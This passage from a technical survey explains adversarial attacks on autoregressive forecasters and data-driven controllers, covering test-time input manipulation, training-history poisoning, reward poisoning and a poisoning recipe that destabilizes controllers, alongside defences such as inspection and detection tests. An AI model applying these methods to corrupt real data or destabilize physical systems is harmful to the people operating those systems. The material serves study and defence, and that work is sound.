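Every forecast, however far ahead, is a weighted sum of the two inputs. If Alice adds 1 to Tuesday's value, Friday's forecast falls by 0.475, whatever the true values are.

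Alfeld and his co-authors do this substitution for any order d and horizon h (the number of days Bob forecasts) with a one-step matrix S. It acts on a column of the last h values. Multiplying by S drops the oldest value, moves the others up one place and puts the next forecast at the bottom. For the one-week model its rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, 0.5). Bob has only two past values, so the column starts with a zero:

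(0, 1, 2) → (1, 2, 0.4) → (2, 0.4, −1) → (0.4, −1, −0.74)

After h multiplications, only forecasts remain. Bob's forecasts are therefore f = Sʰx, where x is the padded column of past values. Alice's changes δ need the same padding, which a matrix Z of zeros and ones provides. Her attack turns the forecasts into

Sʰ(x + Zδ) = f + Bδ, where B = SʰZ

B has a row for each forecast and a column for each value that Alice can change. In the example, its rows are (−0.6, 0.5), (−0.3, −0.35) and (0.21, −0.475). Including a constant in Bob's model shifts f but does not change B.

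Alice needs Bob's weights to compute B. In the one-week example, she could work them out from three forecasts and Tuesday's value. If Bob also publishes Saturday's forecast, 0.23, she doesn't need Tuesday's value. Friday's forecast depends only on Wednesday's and Thursday's, and Saturday's only on Thursday's and Friday's, which gives her two equations for two weights. In general, she can recover the weights of a model of order d without a constant from 2d consecutive forecasts, if the equations are independent. Rounding in the published forecasts limits how precisely she can recover them.

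### The quadratic program

Alice picks a target series t, with one value for each day that Bob forecasts. Her loss is the weighted squared distance between his forecasts and her target:

(f + Bδ − t)ᵀ W (f + Bδ − t)

In the simplest case, W is a diagonal matrix that lists how much she cares about each day. To care twice as much about Friday as about the other days, she sets its entry to 2. (The paper's example uses √2, which doesn't match this formula.) Multiplying out, halving the result and dropping the terms that don't contain δ leaves

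½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, where Q = BᵀWB and c = BᵀW(f − t)

This function is convex because δᵀQδ is a weighted sum of squares and can't be negative. If Alice's limits are linear inequalities, her problem is a standard quadratic program, and any local optimum is also global. Mei and Zhu's gradient method did not, in general, guarantee a global optimum.

Suppose Alice wants to raise Friday's forecast from −0.74 to −0.4 without changing Wednesday's or Thursday's, and cares about all three days equally. The best attack lowers Monday's value by 0.02 and Tuesday's by 0.28. Bob then forecasts 0.27 for Wednesday, −0.89 for Thursday and −0.61 for Friday. Friday's forecast rises by only 0.13, instead of the 0.34 she wanted, even though nothing limits the size of her changes.

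### Targets that no input can produce

Alice can't change Friday's forecast without changing Wednesday's or Thursday's, because Bob computes it as 0.5 times Thursday's forecast minus 0.6 times Wednesday's. In the paper's example, the target for Wednesday through Friday is (1, 10, 10), but forecasts of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday make Friday's forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4.

The reachable forecasts in this example form a plane in three-dimensional space. The point on it nearest to (1, 10, 10) is about (−1.09, 11.74, 6.52), at a squared distance of 19.5. Alfeld and his co-authors call this remaining loss Alice's "disappointment". It depends on Bob's model and her target but not on her resources. An unrestricted attacker can always get this close by replacing the past values with ones that produce the nearest reachable forecasts.

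Those past values may be absurd, however. Here Alice would have to report −15.2 for Monday and −20.5 for Tuesday. If she can change each value by at most 0.5, her best attack lowers both by 0.5 and produces forecasts of 0.45, −0.675 and −0.61. Nearly all of her remaining loss comes from this limit.

### Budgets

Attackers face different limits. In the web-traffic example, Alice's botnet can only add visits, up to β a day, so each δ lies between 0 and β. Alfeld and his co-authors use futures markets as their example of an attacker with a total budget.

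In the paper's simplified example, two traders agree on a price for natural gas and settle the difference from the market price a week later. If they agree on $3 per unit for 100 units and the market price turns out to be $3.50, the seller pays the buyer $50. Each trader gains if the other forecasts badly. An attacker with a store of β units of gas can release some of it to inflate past figures, but the additions can't exceed β in total.

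The table shows how such limits affect an Alice who wants Friday's forecast as high as possible and ignores the other days.

| Limit | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Up to 0.5 per day, up or down | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3975 |
| 0.5 in total, up or down | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5025 |
| Additions only, up to 0.5 per day | +0.5 | 0 | −0.635 |

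With a separate limit for each day, Alice uses both limits in full. With a shared limit, she uses all of it on Tuesday, because a one-unit change to Tuesday's value moves Friday's forecast more than twice as far as the same change to the other day's value. If she can only increase values, changing Tuesday's doesn't help her, because raising it would lower Friday's forecast.

The most effective of these attacks also moves Wednesday's forecast from 0.4 to −0.15. Bob may notice on Wednesday that that forecast was badly wrong, but by then he may have acted on the one for Friday.

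### When changes cost money

The owner of the paper mill has no fixed limit on her electricity use, but pays for every departure from normal. Alfeld and his co-authors approximate this cost by λδᵀHδ, where H describes how costly changes are on each day and λ sets the overall price. Alice minimizes

½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ + λδᵀHδ

At the minimum, the gradient Qδ + c + 2λHδ is zero, so

δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹c

whenever the matrix is invertible. She doesn't need a solver.

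Suppose she cares only about Friday, wants a forecast of 0, and penalizes changes to either day equally (H is the identity matrix). With λ = 0.1, she raises Monday's value by 0.33 and lowers Tuesday's by 0.75, which brings Friday's forecast to −0.32. With λ = 0.01 the forecast reaches −0.05, and with λ = 1 it reaches only −0.65. Tuesday's change is always about 2.3 times as large as Monday's, because the size of each change is proportional to that day's effect on Friday's forecast.

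If there is no penalty on changes (λ = 0), the formula fails in this example because Q isn't invertible. Alice can change two values but has only one forecast to hit, so infinitely many attacks hit it exactly. With any positive λ, there is only one optimal attack.

All of this assumes that Alice sees every past value before she chooses her changes. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, study attacks on an environment that is still changing.

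### Tests on artificial series

Alfeld and his co-authors compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. Random tries 100 random attacks and keeps the best. Greedy starts with the latest value because it enters directly into the most forecasts. It makes the change to that value that reduces Alice's loss most, keeps that change fixed, and moves on to the value before it.

Greedy's weakness is that it makes only one pass, so it never revises a choice. Suppose Alice wants forecasts of 0.35, −1.325 and −0.8725 in the one-week example. Adding 0.5 to both Monday and Tuesday produces them exactly. Greedy first adds 0.25 to Tuesday, the best change to Tuesday alone, and then adds 0.35 to Monday. This leaves about a fifth of the original loss. Changing Tuesday again would reduce it further.

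In the first experiment, Alfeld and his co-authors randomly drew four stationary models of order 5 and gave each 1,000 random targets for a seven-day forecast. Alice could raise or lower each past value by up to a third. By definition the optimal attack did at least as well as the others, but its lead varied from model to model. Greedy tended to beat Random on one model and lose to it on another, and neither was clearly better on the remaining two. They write that it was "unclear that Alice obtains significant gains" from the optimal attack over the simpler ones.

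Alice's disappointment had a similar distribution for all four models because of the geometry of the test. Seven forecasts computed from five inputs must satisfy two equations, so the reachable forecasts occupy five of seven dimensions. The targets were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which favors no direction, so their squared distance from the reachable forecasts averages 2 for any such model.

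The second experiment used 1,000 models with one target each. The optimal attack was clearly better than both alternatives, and Greedy was only slightly better than Random. This result is stronger evidence of a general advantage because it doesn't depend on four particular models. The summaries in both experiments leave out much of the worst 5% of results, which formed long tails. The targets were random noise, whereas a real attacker would probably want something simpler, such as a higher price on a certain day.

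### Natural gas prices

The third experiment comes closer to such an attacker. Alfeld and his co-authors took US natural gas futures prices from 2014, subtracted the average and fitted a model of order 5 by the Yule–Walker method, which calculates the weights from the series' correlations with its own past. Bob uses it to forecast the next ten days. One attacker, Alice High, wants peaks of 0.15 in his forecast on the fifth and tenth days, and another, Alice Low, wants dips of the same size. Both care ten times as much about those two days as about the others. Each can add at most 0.1 to the past prices in total and can't lower any of them.

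Alice High's attack worked very well for both peaks and came close to the closest reachable forecast to her target. Alice Low got her second dip but fell short on the first, although an unrestricted attack could have produced it. She has to lower forecasts by raising past prices, which works only where a past price has a negative effect on a later forecast.

The weights may also explain the missing dip. As printed, they favour the first and tenth days instead of the fifth and tenth. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiment used those weights, Alice Low had little reason to aim for the first dip.

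The example also makes falsifying the data look easier than it would be. In the futures story, Alice corrupts figures such as the amount of fuel in storage, but this model's only inputs are past prices, which Bob could have checked because they came from a public source.

Finally, the experimenters varied the budget, using the same gas prices with 1,000 different targets and a separate limit on each day. With a large budget, Greedy did slightly worse than the optimal attack. As the budget shrank, Greedy approached the optimum and Random improved relative to it. At a budget of zero, all three are the same because no attack can change anything.

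Greedy catches up when δ is tiny because the quadratic term ½δᵀQδ in Alice's loss is negligible and only the linear term cᵀδ matters. Each day then contributes to the loss separately, so Greedy makes the right choice for every day without looking ahead. With a small budget, Alice therefore gains little from solving the full problem, and Bob benefits from limiting her budget.

### What Bob should inspect

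*Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2017) examines how Bob can defend himself. Bob can't change his model, but he can restrict Alice, for example by verifying one of his inputs independently, as an insurer might check an applicant's age with a third party. He knows the limits on Alice's changes, but not her target, her loss function or what the changes cost her.

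The paper treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Bob first picks a defence and makes both it and his model public. Alice then chooses her attack, knowing the defence, the model and the true inputs. Bob's loss is the distance between the forecasts he makes and those he would have made from the true inputs. He never learns its size because he never sees those inputs.

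Bob doesn't know what Alice wants, so he prepares for an imaginary attacker whose only aim is to move his forecasts as far as possible. No real attacker under the same limits can move them further, and Alice would move them just as far if her target were the forecast this attacker would produce. Bob can therefore choose the defence that minimizes the greatest possible damage without knowing her aim.

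For a linear forecaster, he can calculate the greatest possible damage before the data arrive, because his forecasts change by Bδ whatever the true values are. Suppose he measures damage by the total squared change in his forecasts, and Alice's changes satisfy Σδᵢ² ≤ c². The greatest damage is then c²σ², where σ is the largest singular value of B, the greatest factor by which B can lengthen a vector. Alice's most damaging attack points in the direction that B lengthens most. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives both σ and this direction.

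The method also covers unequal weights. If Bob weights his errors by a matrix W = VᵀV and Alice's limit is δᵀGᵀGδ ≤ c², he uses VBG⁻¹ in place of B.

The difficulty of finding the most damaging attack depends on the form of Alice's limit. If each day has a separate limit, as with the botnet, the problem is NP-hard in general, but it need not be hard for a short model. The most damaging attack pushes each day's value up or down to its limit, so with five past values Bob could check all 32 combinations.

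### Which day matters most

If Bob inspects a day, Alice can't lie about it, so he deletes that day's column from B and recomputes the greatest damage she can do. He does this for each day in turn and inspects the day whose deletion leaves the least damage.

The table does this for the one-week model and for the 2017 paper's example, in which Bob uses Wednesday's and Thursday's stock prices to forecast Friday's and Saturday's, with weights 1.5 and −1. In both cases c = 1.

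| Day inspected | Greatest damage, weights 0.5 and −0.6, three forecasts | Greatest damage, weights 1.5 and −1, two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 6.92 |
| Earlier day | 0.60 | 3.81 |
| Later day | 0.49 | 3.25 |

Inspecting the later day is better in both examples. It cuts the greatest damage by 42% in the one-week model and by 53% in the stock example.

The experiments on real prices gave much larger reductions. Alfeld and colleagues fitted models of order 5 to about a month of daily prices in each of ten futures markets, including gold, silver, rough rice, the Russian ruble and the Nasdaq 100, and forecast seven days ahead. Inspecting the best day reduced the greatest damage an attacker could do by amounts ranging from 78% for the ruble to more than 97% for silver. These percentages don't depend on c, because the damage is proportional to c² with or without an inspection.

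In all ten markets, the best day to inspect was the last one, which also had the largest weight. This helps explain the large reductions. If a model forecast the latest price for every future day, inspecting that price would prevent all the possible damage. The more of its weight a model puts on the last day, the closer it comes to this case. The one-week model spreads its weight more evenly, so inspecting a single day prevents less of the damage.

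The percentages describe the worst case the formula allows, not losses from actual attacks. An attacker with a different goal might do little damage, and Bob's inspection might then save him much less. The calculation also assumes that an inspection always uncovers the true value.

Neither inspecting the last day nor inspecting the day with the largest weight works in general, although either rule would have worked in every one of these markets. In the one-week model, Monday has the larger weight in absolute terms (−0.6), but Tuesday is the better day to inspect because it has more influence on Thursday's and Friday's forecasts.

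Alfeld and his co-authors tested both rules on 10,000 random stationary models of order 5. The day with the largest weight was the best choice in about 55% of the models, the last day was best in about 49%, and neither was best in about 24%. They also mapped the best choice for models of order 2 and found boundaries shaped like a bat's wings, which changed with the forecast horizon. Bob doesn't need a rule of thumb, however, because the full calculation takes very little time.

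### Other measures of damage

Bob could use the same calculation to choose between several models by comparing the greatest damage possible under each. He could also measure damage differently. If Alice has a total budget of 1 for absolute changes and Bob adds up his absolute errors, the greatest damage is the largest column sum of B, ignoring signs. In the one-week model that is 1.325, from spending everything on Tuesday. If she can instead change every day by up to 1 and Bob cares about his single largest error, it is the largest row sum, which is 1.1 for Wednesday. (The 2017 paper assigns the row and column sums the wrong way round.)

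The experiments used only the simplest case, in which Bob cares equally about every forecast and Alice can change every day's value equally easily. The best day to inspect can depend on both assumptions. If Alice could change Monday's value twice as far as Tuesday's in the one-week model, the damage she could do by changing Monday alone would rise from 0.49 to 1.98, and Bob should inspect Monday instead.

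Choi and Alfeld, in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, find a similar problem with relying on the simplest case. They study linear models that predict several quantities at once using a limited number of underlying patterns. This restriction has no effect on the greatest damage an attacker can do when all weights are equal and all limits are equal, but it can change that damage dramatically when they are unequal. They criticize the field for studying the equal case almost exclusively.

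In later work, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) apply the singular-value calculation to Spacetime, a modern neural forecaster that carries a hidden state forward in time. They get an exact answer only for a simplified, linear version of the network in which the nonlinear layers do nothing.

Their analysis also shows that the danger grows with the horizon if the model amplifies its own errors. In a model of order 1, for example, adding 1 to the latest value changes the tenth forecast by 0.35 if the weight is 0.9, but by 2.59 if it is 1.1.

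Anand and Pappas argue that fixed budgets describe real attackers poorly, because real attackers worry more about detection than about the size of their changes. Their main attacker can therefore make any change that doesn't set off Bob's alarm more often than honest data would, and she tries only to make his forecasts as wrong as possible. They leave attacks that steer the network towards a chosen forecast to future work, although *Fre-CW* (2025) had already attempted this against other neural forecasters.

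## Poisoning the history from which a forecaster is learned

Checking the latest input doesn't protect Bob if Alice altered the historical series before he fitted his model. In 2019 Alfeld and colleagues showed how to compute such an attack on an autoregressive model that Bob fits by least squares. This attack is harder to compute than the one on Lake Mendota's ice records, because autoregression uses most values in the series both as targets and as inputs for predicting later values.

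### The Hankel transformation

Suppose Bob wants to fit an AR(2) model to six values, a to f. He first rearranges them into a table, with one row for each value that has two values before it:

| Target | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

He can then give the table to any regression program, with the first column as the responses and the other two as the features. This is the Hankel transformation, named after Hankel matrices, in which every rising diagonal repeats the same value.

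If Alice changes c, she changes the target in the last row and a feature in each of the two rows above it. In an AR(d) model, any value with at least d values on each side of it is a target in one row and a feature in d rows. Values near the ends appear less often, with a used only as a feature and f only as a target.

Earlier attacks on linear regression don't fit this situation, because Alice can't change a quarter's profit as a target without also changing it as a feature. Mei and Zhu's attacker changed only the targets (the counts of frozen days), and a 2018 attack by Jagielski and colleagues followed the gradient only for the features.

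For example, Bob fits an AR(1) model without a constant to the series 1, 2, 1, 2. His weight is the sum of each feature times its target, divided by the sum of the squared features, which is 6/6 = 1. Alice then raises the third value to 1.5.

| Where the third value changes | Sum of products | Sum of squared features | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| As a target only | 7 | 6 | 1.167 |
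| As a feature only | 7 | 7.25 | 0.966 |
| As both | 8 | 7.25 | 1.103 |

Only the last row describes an attack that Alice can carry out. A method that accounted for only the targets would overestimate the effect, and one that accounted for only the features would get its direction wrong.

The double role also limits what she can achieve. In an ordinary regression through the origin, she could produce any slope by changing one target, provided its feature isn't zero. Here, if she sets the third value to v, Bob's weight is (2 + 4v)/(5 + v²). This weight peaks at about 1.117 when v is 1.79 and falls towards zero as v grows further, so she can't give him a weight of 1.2 by changing this value alone.

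### A gradient in two parts

Alice looks for changes δ to the series that minimize ½‖θ − θ*‖², half the squared distance between Bob's weights and her target model, within a limit on the size of δ. She uses projected gradient descent and the same implicit derivative as Mei and Zhu. If D is Bob's table, the chain rule splits her gradient into

(θ − θ*)ᵀ × dθ/dD × dD/dδ

The learner term, dθ/dD, describes how Bob's weights change with each entry in his table. The transformation term, dD/dδ, describes how each entry changes with each value in the original series.

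To find the learner term, write X for the features and y for the targets. Least squares gives weights that satisfy XᵀXθ = Xᵀy. If Alice makes small changes dX and dy, the weights have to move by

dθ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ [Xᵀdy + dXᵀ(y − Xθ) − XᵀdX θ]

to keep the two sides equal. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing targets, and the other two are the effect of changing features. For a model with one weight, changing target yᵢ moves the weight at a rate of xᵢ/Σx², and changing feature xᵢ moves it at a rate of (yᵢ − 2θxᵢ)/Σx².

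The transformation term for the Hankel table contains only zeros and ones, because every entry in the table is a copy of one value in the series. With 100 values and a model of order 7, the table has 93 rows and 744 entries, and this matrix records which value each entry came from. Multiplying the two terms adds up a value's effects over all the places where it appears. For the series 1, 2, 1, 2, the result is:

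| Value | Effect as a target | Effect as a feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0 | 0 |
| Second | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Third | +1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Fourth | +1/6 | none | +1/6 |

To increase Bob's weight, Alice should lower the second value and raise the third and fourth. Changing them by −0.2, +0.2 and +0.1 gives him a weight of 1.141. If she treated the values only as targets, she would raise the second one, which would lower the weight.

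Splitting the gradient makes further preprocessing easy to handle. If Bob applies one transformation and then another, Alice multiplies their derivatives and leaves the learner term as it is. Neural network training uses the same chain rule to pass derivatives back through the layers. Alfeld and his co-authors also derive the terms for adding a column of ones, which gives the model a constant, and for adding powers of a feature, which lets a linear regression fit a curve. Both transformations keep features and targets separate.

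She does need to know which steps Bob uses. If he subtracts the average from the series before building his table, his weight on the clean data is −1, and the four effects become −1/3, +1/3, +1/3 and −1/3. The second and fourth have changed sign, so an attacker who didn't know about this step would push both values the wrong way.

Because Bob's weights are not a linear function of the series, gradient descent may stop at a local optimum.

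### Checking the experiment

Alfeld and his co-authors tested the attack on artificial data. They drew 100 random stationary models of order 7, generated a series of 100 values from each with noise of variance 1, and fitted a model to each series. For each fitted model they drew 150 targets, 50 at each of three distances, which they set at the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles of the distances between the fitted models. Alice's budget C limits the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of her squared changes. If she spread a budget of 0.25 evenly over the 100 values, she would change each by 0.025.

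The table gives her average loss. The first row, which is not in the paper, gives the loss formula's value if she does nothing.

| Budget C | Target at distance 1.294 | Target at distance 1.399 | Target at distance 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (calculated) | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2.0 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

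Alfeld and his co-authors write that even the smallest budget moves Bob's model by 0.911 on average when the target is nearest. They get this figure by subtracting the loss of 0.393 from the distance of 1.294, which should give 0.901. But the loss is half a squared distance, so it can't be subtracted from a distance. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a distance of √(2 × 0.393) = 0.887, so the attack brought the model about 0.41 closer to the target, less than half of what they claim.

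Even 0.41 is doubtful. On these figures, the first 0.25 of budget lowers the loss by 0.444, and the next 0.25 lowers it by only 0.024. The effect of a small attack should be roughly proportional to its size, and extending the table's trend back to a budget of zero gives a loss of about 0.42, not 0.84. Either the effect levels off abruptly below 0.25, or the printed losses and distances are on different scales. The loss without an attack would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report it.

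The number of attacks is also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 45,000, which is 100 series times 150 targets times three attackers. With the four budgets in the table, the total would be 60,000. The text refers to three attackers in some places and four in others, so one budget may have been added late.

Comparing budgets at the same target distance is safer, since a scaling error would affect each budget equally. An eightfold increase in the budget lowers the average loss by 25% for the nearest targets, 22% for the middle ones and 20% for the furthest.

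Alfeld and his co-authors were most surprised by how fast the loss grew with distance. The furthest targets are 17% further away than the nearest, but with the smallest budget the loss is 84% higher. Squaring the distance explains part of this, since it turns 17% into 37%, and the relative gap widens further if Alice removes the same amount of distance in each case. They doubt that local optima explain the rest, because larger budgets kept helping without tapering off. But the gains do taper off for the nearest targets, where the loss falls by 0.096 per unit of budget between the first two budgets, then by 0.072 and finally by 0.039. This doesn't prove that the search got stuck, because the best possible attacks might show the same pattern. Restarting the search from several points would be a better test.

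The experiment includes no comparison with random changes or a simpler attack. It also measures the distance between weights, but Alice, who is selling her company, cares about Bob's forecasts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the method works and that larger budgets help, but it doesn't show how much she would have to alter real profit figures to raise the price.

### Poisoning recorded rewards

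Some learners use a history to decide how to act as well as to predict what comes next. In batch reinforcement learning, Bob has a fixed record of situations, the actions someone took in them, and the rewards and situations that followed. He uses it to estimate how the world responds to actions and how much reward each action brings, and then computes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation.

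In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) study an attack in which Alice wants Bob to learn a particular policy and can change only the recorded rewards. This restriction makes her problem easier because rewards are only targets in Bob's regressions, so changing them doesn't affect his estimate of how the world moves from one situation to the next. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the long-run value of each action under the target policy is a linear function of the rewards. Alice's problem is then convex, with linear constraints, so she can find the global optimum.

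Their smallest example has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, and Bob discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. Alice wants Bob always to move, with moving better by at least 1. The two states are equally good, so only the immediate rewards matter. She must turn an advantage of 1 for staying into an advantage of 1 for moving. Because effort is measured by squared changes, she does best to split the change evenly, lowering both rewards for staying to 0 and raising both rewards for moving to 1.

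Ma et al. prove that, for any target policy, there is a set of rewards that will teach it to this kind of learner. The effort required grows in proportion to how much worse the target policy looks on the clean data, plus the margin. Alice can estimate this effort before she computes the attack.

They also attack a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic penalty on the state and the control. In their example, a simulated vehicle learns from 400 recorded steps to drive to (0, 0), and the attack makes it drive close to (0, 1) instead. The attack typically changes a reward by about 0.04, while the typical reward is about 5.6 in size.

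In this case Alice can't teach Bob every policy, so she picks her target by solving the control problem with her own penalty function. The constraints on Bob's estimate of the penalty make it hard to find the attack that takes the least effort, so Ma and co-authors solve a stricter convex problem instead. They guarantee the best solution to that problem, but it may take more effort than the best solution to the original.

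### Poisoning the record of a physical system

Engineers call it system identification when they estimate how a physical system behaves from a record of its inputs and outputs. A common model is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise

where x is the system's state (such as temperatures and pressures), u is the control input, and A and B are matrices. Without the input, this is an AR(1) model for several quantities at once. Each recorded state again serves as a target for one step and a feature for the next.

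Data-driven control computes a controller directly from the record, without fitting a model. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, write attacks on it as a bilevel problem and use the same implicit gradient as Mei and Zhu. One method they attack fits the controller by least squares, with the recorded inputs as targets and features computed from the recorded outputs. Alice can therefore change the targets without changing the features. If she can change the inputs without limit, she can make Bob choose any controller of the type he is fitting.

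How much Alice has to change the data depends on the experiment that produced it. Engineers want inputs that vary enough to excite every part of the system's behaviour. Russo and Proutiere derive a bound that implies such variation makes the controller's parameters harder to shift, but it is at best a guide for small attacks. Suppose the controller is a single number, fitted to one input of 1 and one output of 1, so that Bob learns 1. If Alice reports the output as 0.1, he learns 10, a change of 9, but the bound allows a change of only 0.9. In Russo and Proutiere's simulations, more exciting signals sometimes made it easier for an attack to produce an unstable system. A small shift in the parameters can matter more than a large one if it makes the system unstable.

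These attackers know how Bob computes his controller. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that Alice doesn't need to know this, or to know A or B. She makes the record look as if it came from a system with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number she chooses.

Suppose the real system has one state and follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), and Alice chooses δ = −2. Bob's data now fit x(t+1) = −1.5x(t) + u(t). He can stabilize that system by setting u(t) = 1.5x(t), which brings the state to zero in one step. On the real system, the same rule gives x(t+1) = 2x(t), so the state doubles at every step.

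Any other controller that Bob believed to be stabilizing would also have failed. Such a controller multiplies the apparent state by a number with magnitude less than 1. The real multiplier differs from the apparent one by 2, so its magnitude must be greater than 1. Digge and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of states if δ has magnitude at least 2. If the magnitude of δ is below 2, at least one controller stabilizes both the apparent and real systems, and Bob might happen to choose it.

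The simplest way to produce such a record is to add δ times each state to the state that follows it, but only where the later state serves as a target. As with the four-value series, this works only if Bob stores the data as separate before-and-after pairs or as matrices that Alice can edit, rather than as a single history. For a single history, Digge and colleagues build a false trajectory step by step, so that each false state follows from the last under the altered system and the true inputs. Alice doesn't know the altered system, but she can work out its next state from combinations of the recorded data.

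Digge and colleagues describe the false record as difficult to detect because it is a consistent trajectory of a linear system. But its values grow if the real system is stable when left alone. Such a system has multipliers below 1 in size, and shifting them by 2 puts them all above 1, so the false record describes an unstable system. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with 15 recorded steps, the false states were far from the true ones after a few steps. An engineer who knew the plausible range of the readings might well notice. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could anticipate the controller might succeed with much smaller changes.

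A system's owner can also use poisoning as a defence. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the owner adds calculated disturbances to the data so that an eavesdropper learns a poor model. The owner has no access to that model. The disturbances damaged models fitted by N4SID, a standard identification method, more than Gaussian noise of the same average size did.

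### Can the data reveal the attack?

Limiting the size of the changes does not by itself hide them. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, asks what the poisoned record looks like to someone who tests it. If Alice changes the states by Δx and the inputs by Δu, the true model still fits the record, but with the extra noise

Δx(t+1) − AΔx(t) − BΔu(t)

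The first term arises because each state is a target, and the second because it is also a feature. Bob can test whether his fitted model's errors behave like ordinary noise, for instance by checking that they are unrelated to one another over time. Alice therefore has to limit the test statistics as well as the size of her changes, and Russo designs an attack that does both.

An attack that changes the data greatly can still pass some tests. In one of Russo's examples, the true system is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) plus noise, and Bob's inputs were random numbers from a bell curve. Alice replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same curve. No test of the inputs alone can distinguish the new numbers from the originals, but the new ones are unrelated to the system's behavior, so Bob's estimate of the 0.5 tends to zero as the record gets longer. Bob could still become suspicious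 if he expected the inputs to affect the system. With 1,000 steps, a standard statistic for testing whether they have any effect was 233 on the clean data and 0.15 on the poisoned data.

Without such expectations, no test of the data set alone can certify that it is clean if an attacker can alter even one sensor's stored record arbitrarily, as Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*. Suppose a sensor's record shows 10, 12 and 11. These may be the true readings, or the true readings may have been 20, 24 and 22, which Alice halved. The data set is the same in both cases, so every test gives the same result. Extra sensors don't remove the problem, because Bob doesn't know how their readings should be related. If he did, as engineers with a trusted model do, he could use one sensor to check another.

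The proposed solution is to keep part of the record where Alice can't reach it. Bob first controls the system using only the protected data. As it runs, he collects fresh measurements from all the sensors. Once these are varied enough, he can reconstruct a stretch of the clean history exactly and return to using every sensor. This requires that the protected sensors reveal the system's whole state over time and that nobody tampers with the fresh measurements.

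## Attacks that unfold over time

An attacker like the owner of the paper mill has to act each day without knowing what will happen later. She therefore needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation she might face. Finding the best policy is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines.

In a control problem, the state describes the system at one moment, and the dynamics determine the next state from the current state and the controller's action. The cost adds up whatever the controller wants to avoid. Zhu argues in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* that most attacks on learning systems fit this form. Ordinary data poisoning is the one-step case, in which Alice's action is the whole training set and the dynamics are Bob's learning algorithm. Control theory may have little to offer for a single step, as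 Zhu concedes, but it is more useful when Alice acts repeatedly.

### The attacker's cost

In Chen and Zhu's deployment-time attack, the state is the environment's recent history and the action is the push u(t) that Alice adds to the noise. In the white-box case, she minimizes the expected value of

Σ β(t, t′) × (Bob's forecast at time t for time t′ − her target)² + λ Σ u(t)²

The weights β, each between 0 and 1, specify which forecasts matter to her. She might care about each day's forecast for the next day, about every forecast for one final day, or about all of them. The number λ specifies how much she cares about limiting her effort.

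In their simplest example the environment follows 1 + 0.5x and Bob uses 0.9 + 0.6x. Suppose the state is 0, λ is 0.1, and Alice wants Bob's next-day forecast to be 1. If she does nothing, the state moves to 1 on average and Bob forecasts 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.5. If she pushes by u, the state moves to 1 + u, he forecasts 1.5 + 0.6u, and her cost is

(0.5 + 0.6u)² + 0.1u²

This is smallest at u = −0.3/0.46 = −0.65, which lowers the forecast to about 1.11. Closing the remaining gap would take more effort than it is worth to her. (Chen and Zhu rescale λ to 0.09 for their ten-day simulation. With that value, a single step gives −0.67 and 1.10.)

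### Working backwards

Half of Monday's push is still in the environment on Tuesday, so an attacker who acts on both days should account for this when choosing Monday's push. She can do so by first working out her best action on Tuesday for each push she might make on Monday.

For any state x on Tuesday, the same calculation as before gives a best push of −(0.65 + 0.39x). This rule is a policy because it gives a push for every state she might face. If she follows it, the combined cost of Tuesday's push and the forecast after it is 0.22 × (0.5 + 0.3x)², leaving out the noise. When she adds this to Monday's cost and minimizes the sum, Monday's best push changes from −0.65 to −0.73, because a harder push on Monday saves effort on Tuesday. Her total cost is 0.131, compared with 0.134 if she had optimized each day separately and 0.89 if she had done nothing.

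The same method works for any number of days and any linear environment. Let x now be a column containing a 1 and the recent values. The lowest expected cost from day t onwards is always a quadratic function,

V(x) = xᵀP_t x + q_tᵀx + r_t

After the last day P and q are zero. Alice then computes each day's P and q from those of the day after. If only next-day forecasts matter, the recursion for P is

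P_t = CᵀQC + Aᵀ(I + P_{t+1}BBᵀ/λ)⁻¹P_{t+1}A

Here A contains the environment's weights, C contains Bob's, Q says which forecasts count, and B adds the push to the newest value. (Chen and Zhu's published algorithm has CAᵀQC as the first term, but their derivation gives CᵀQC.) The best push on day t is

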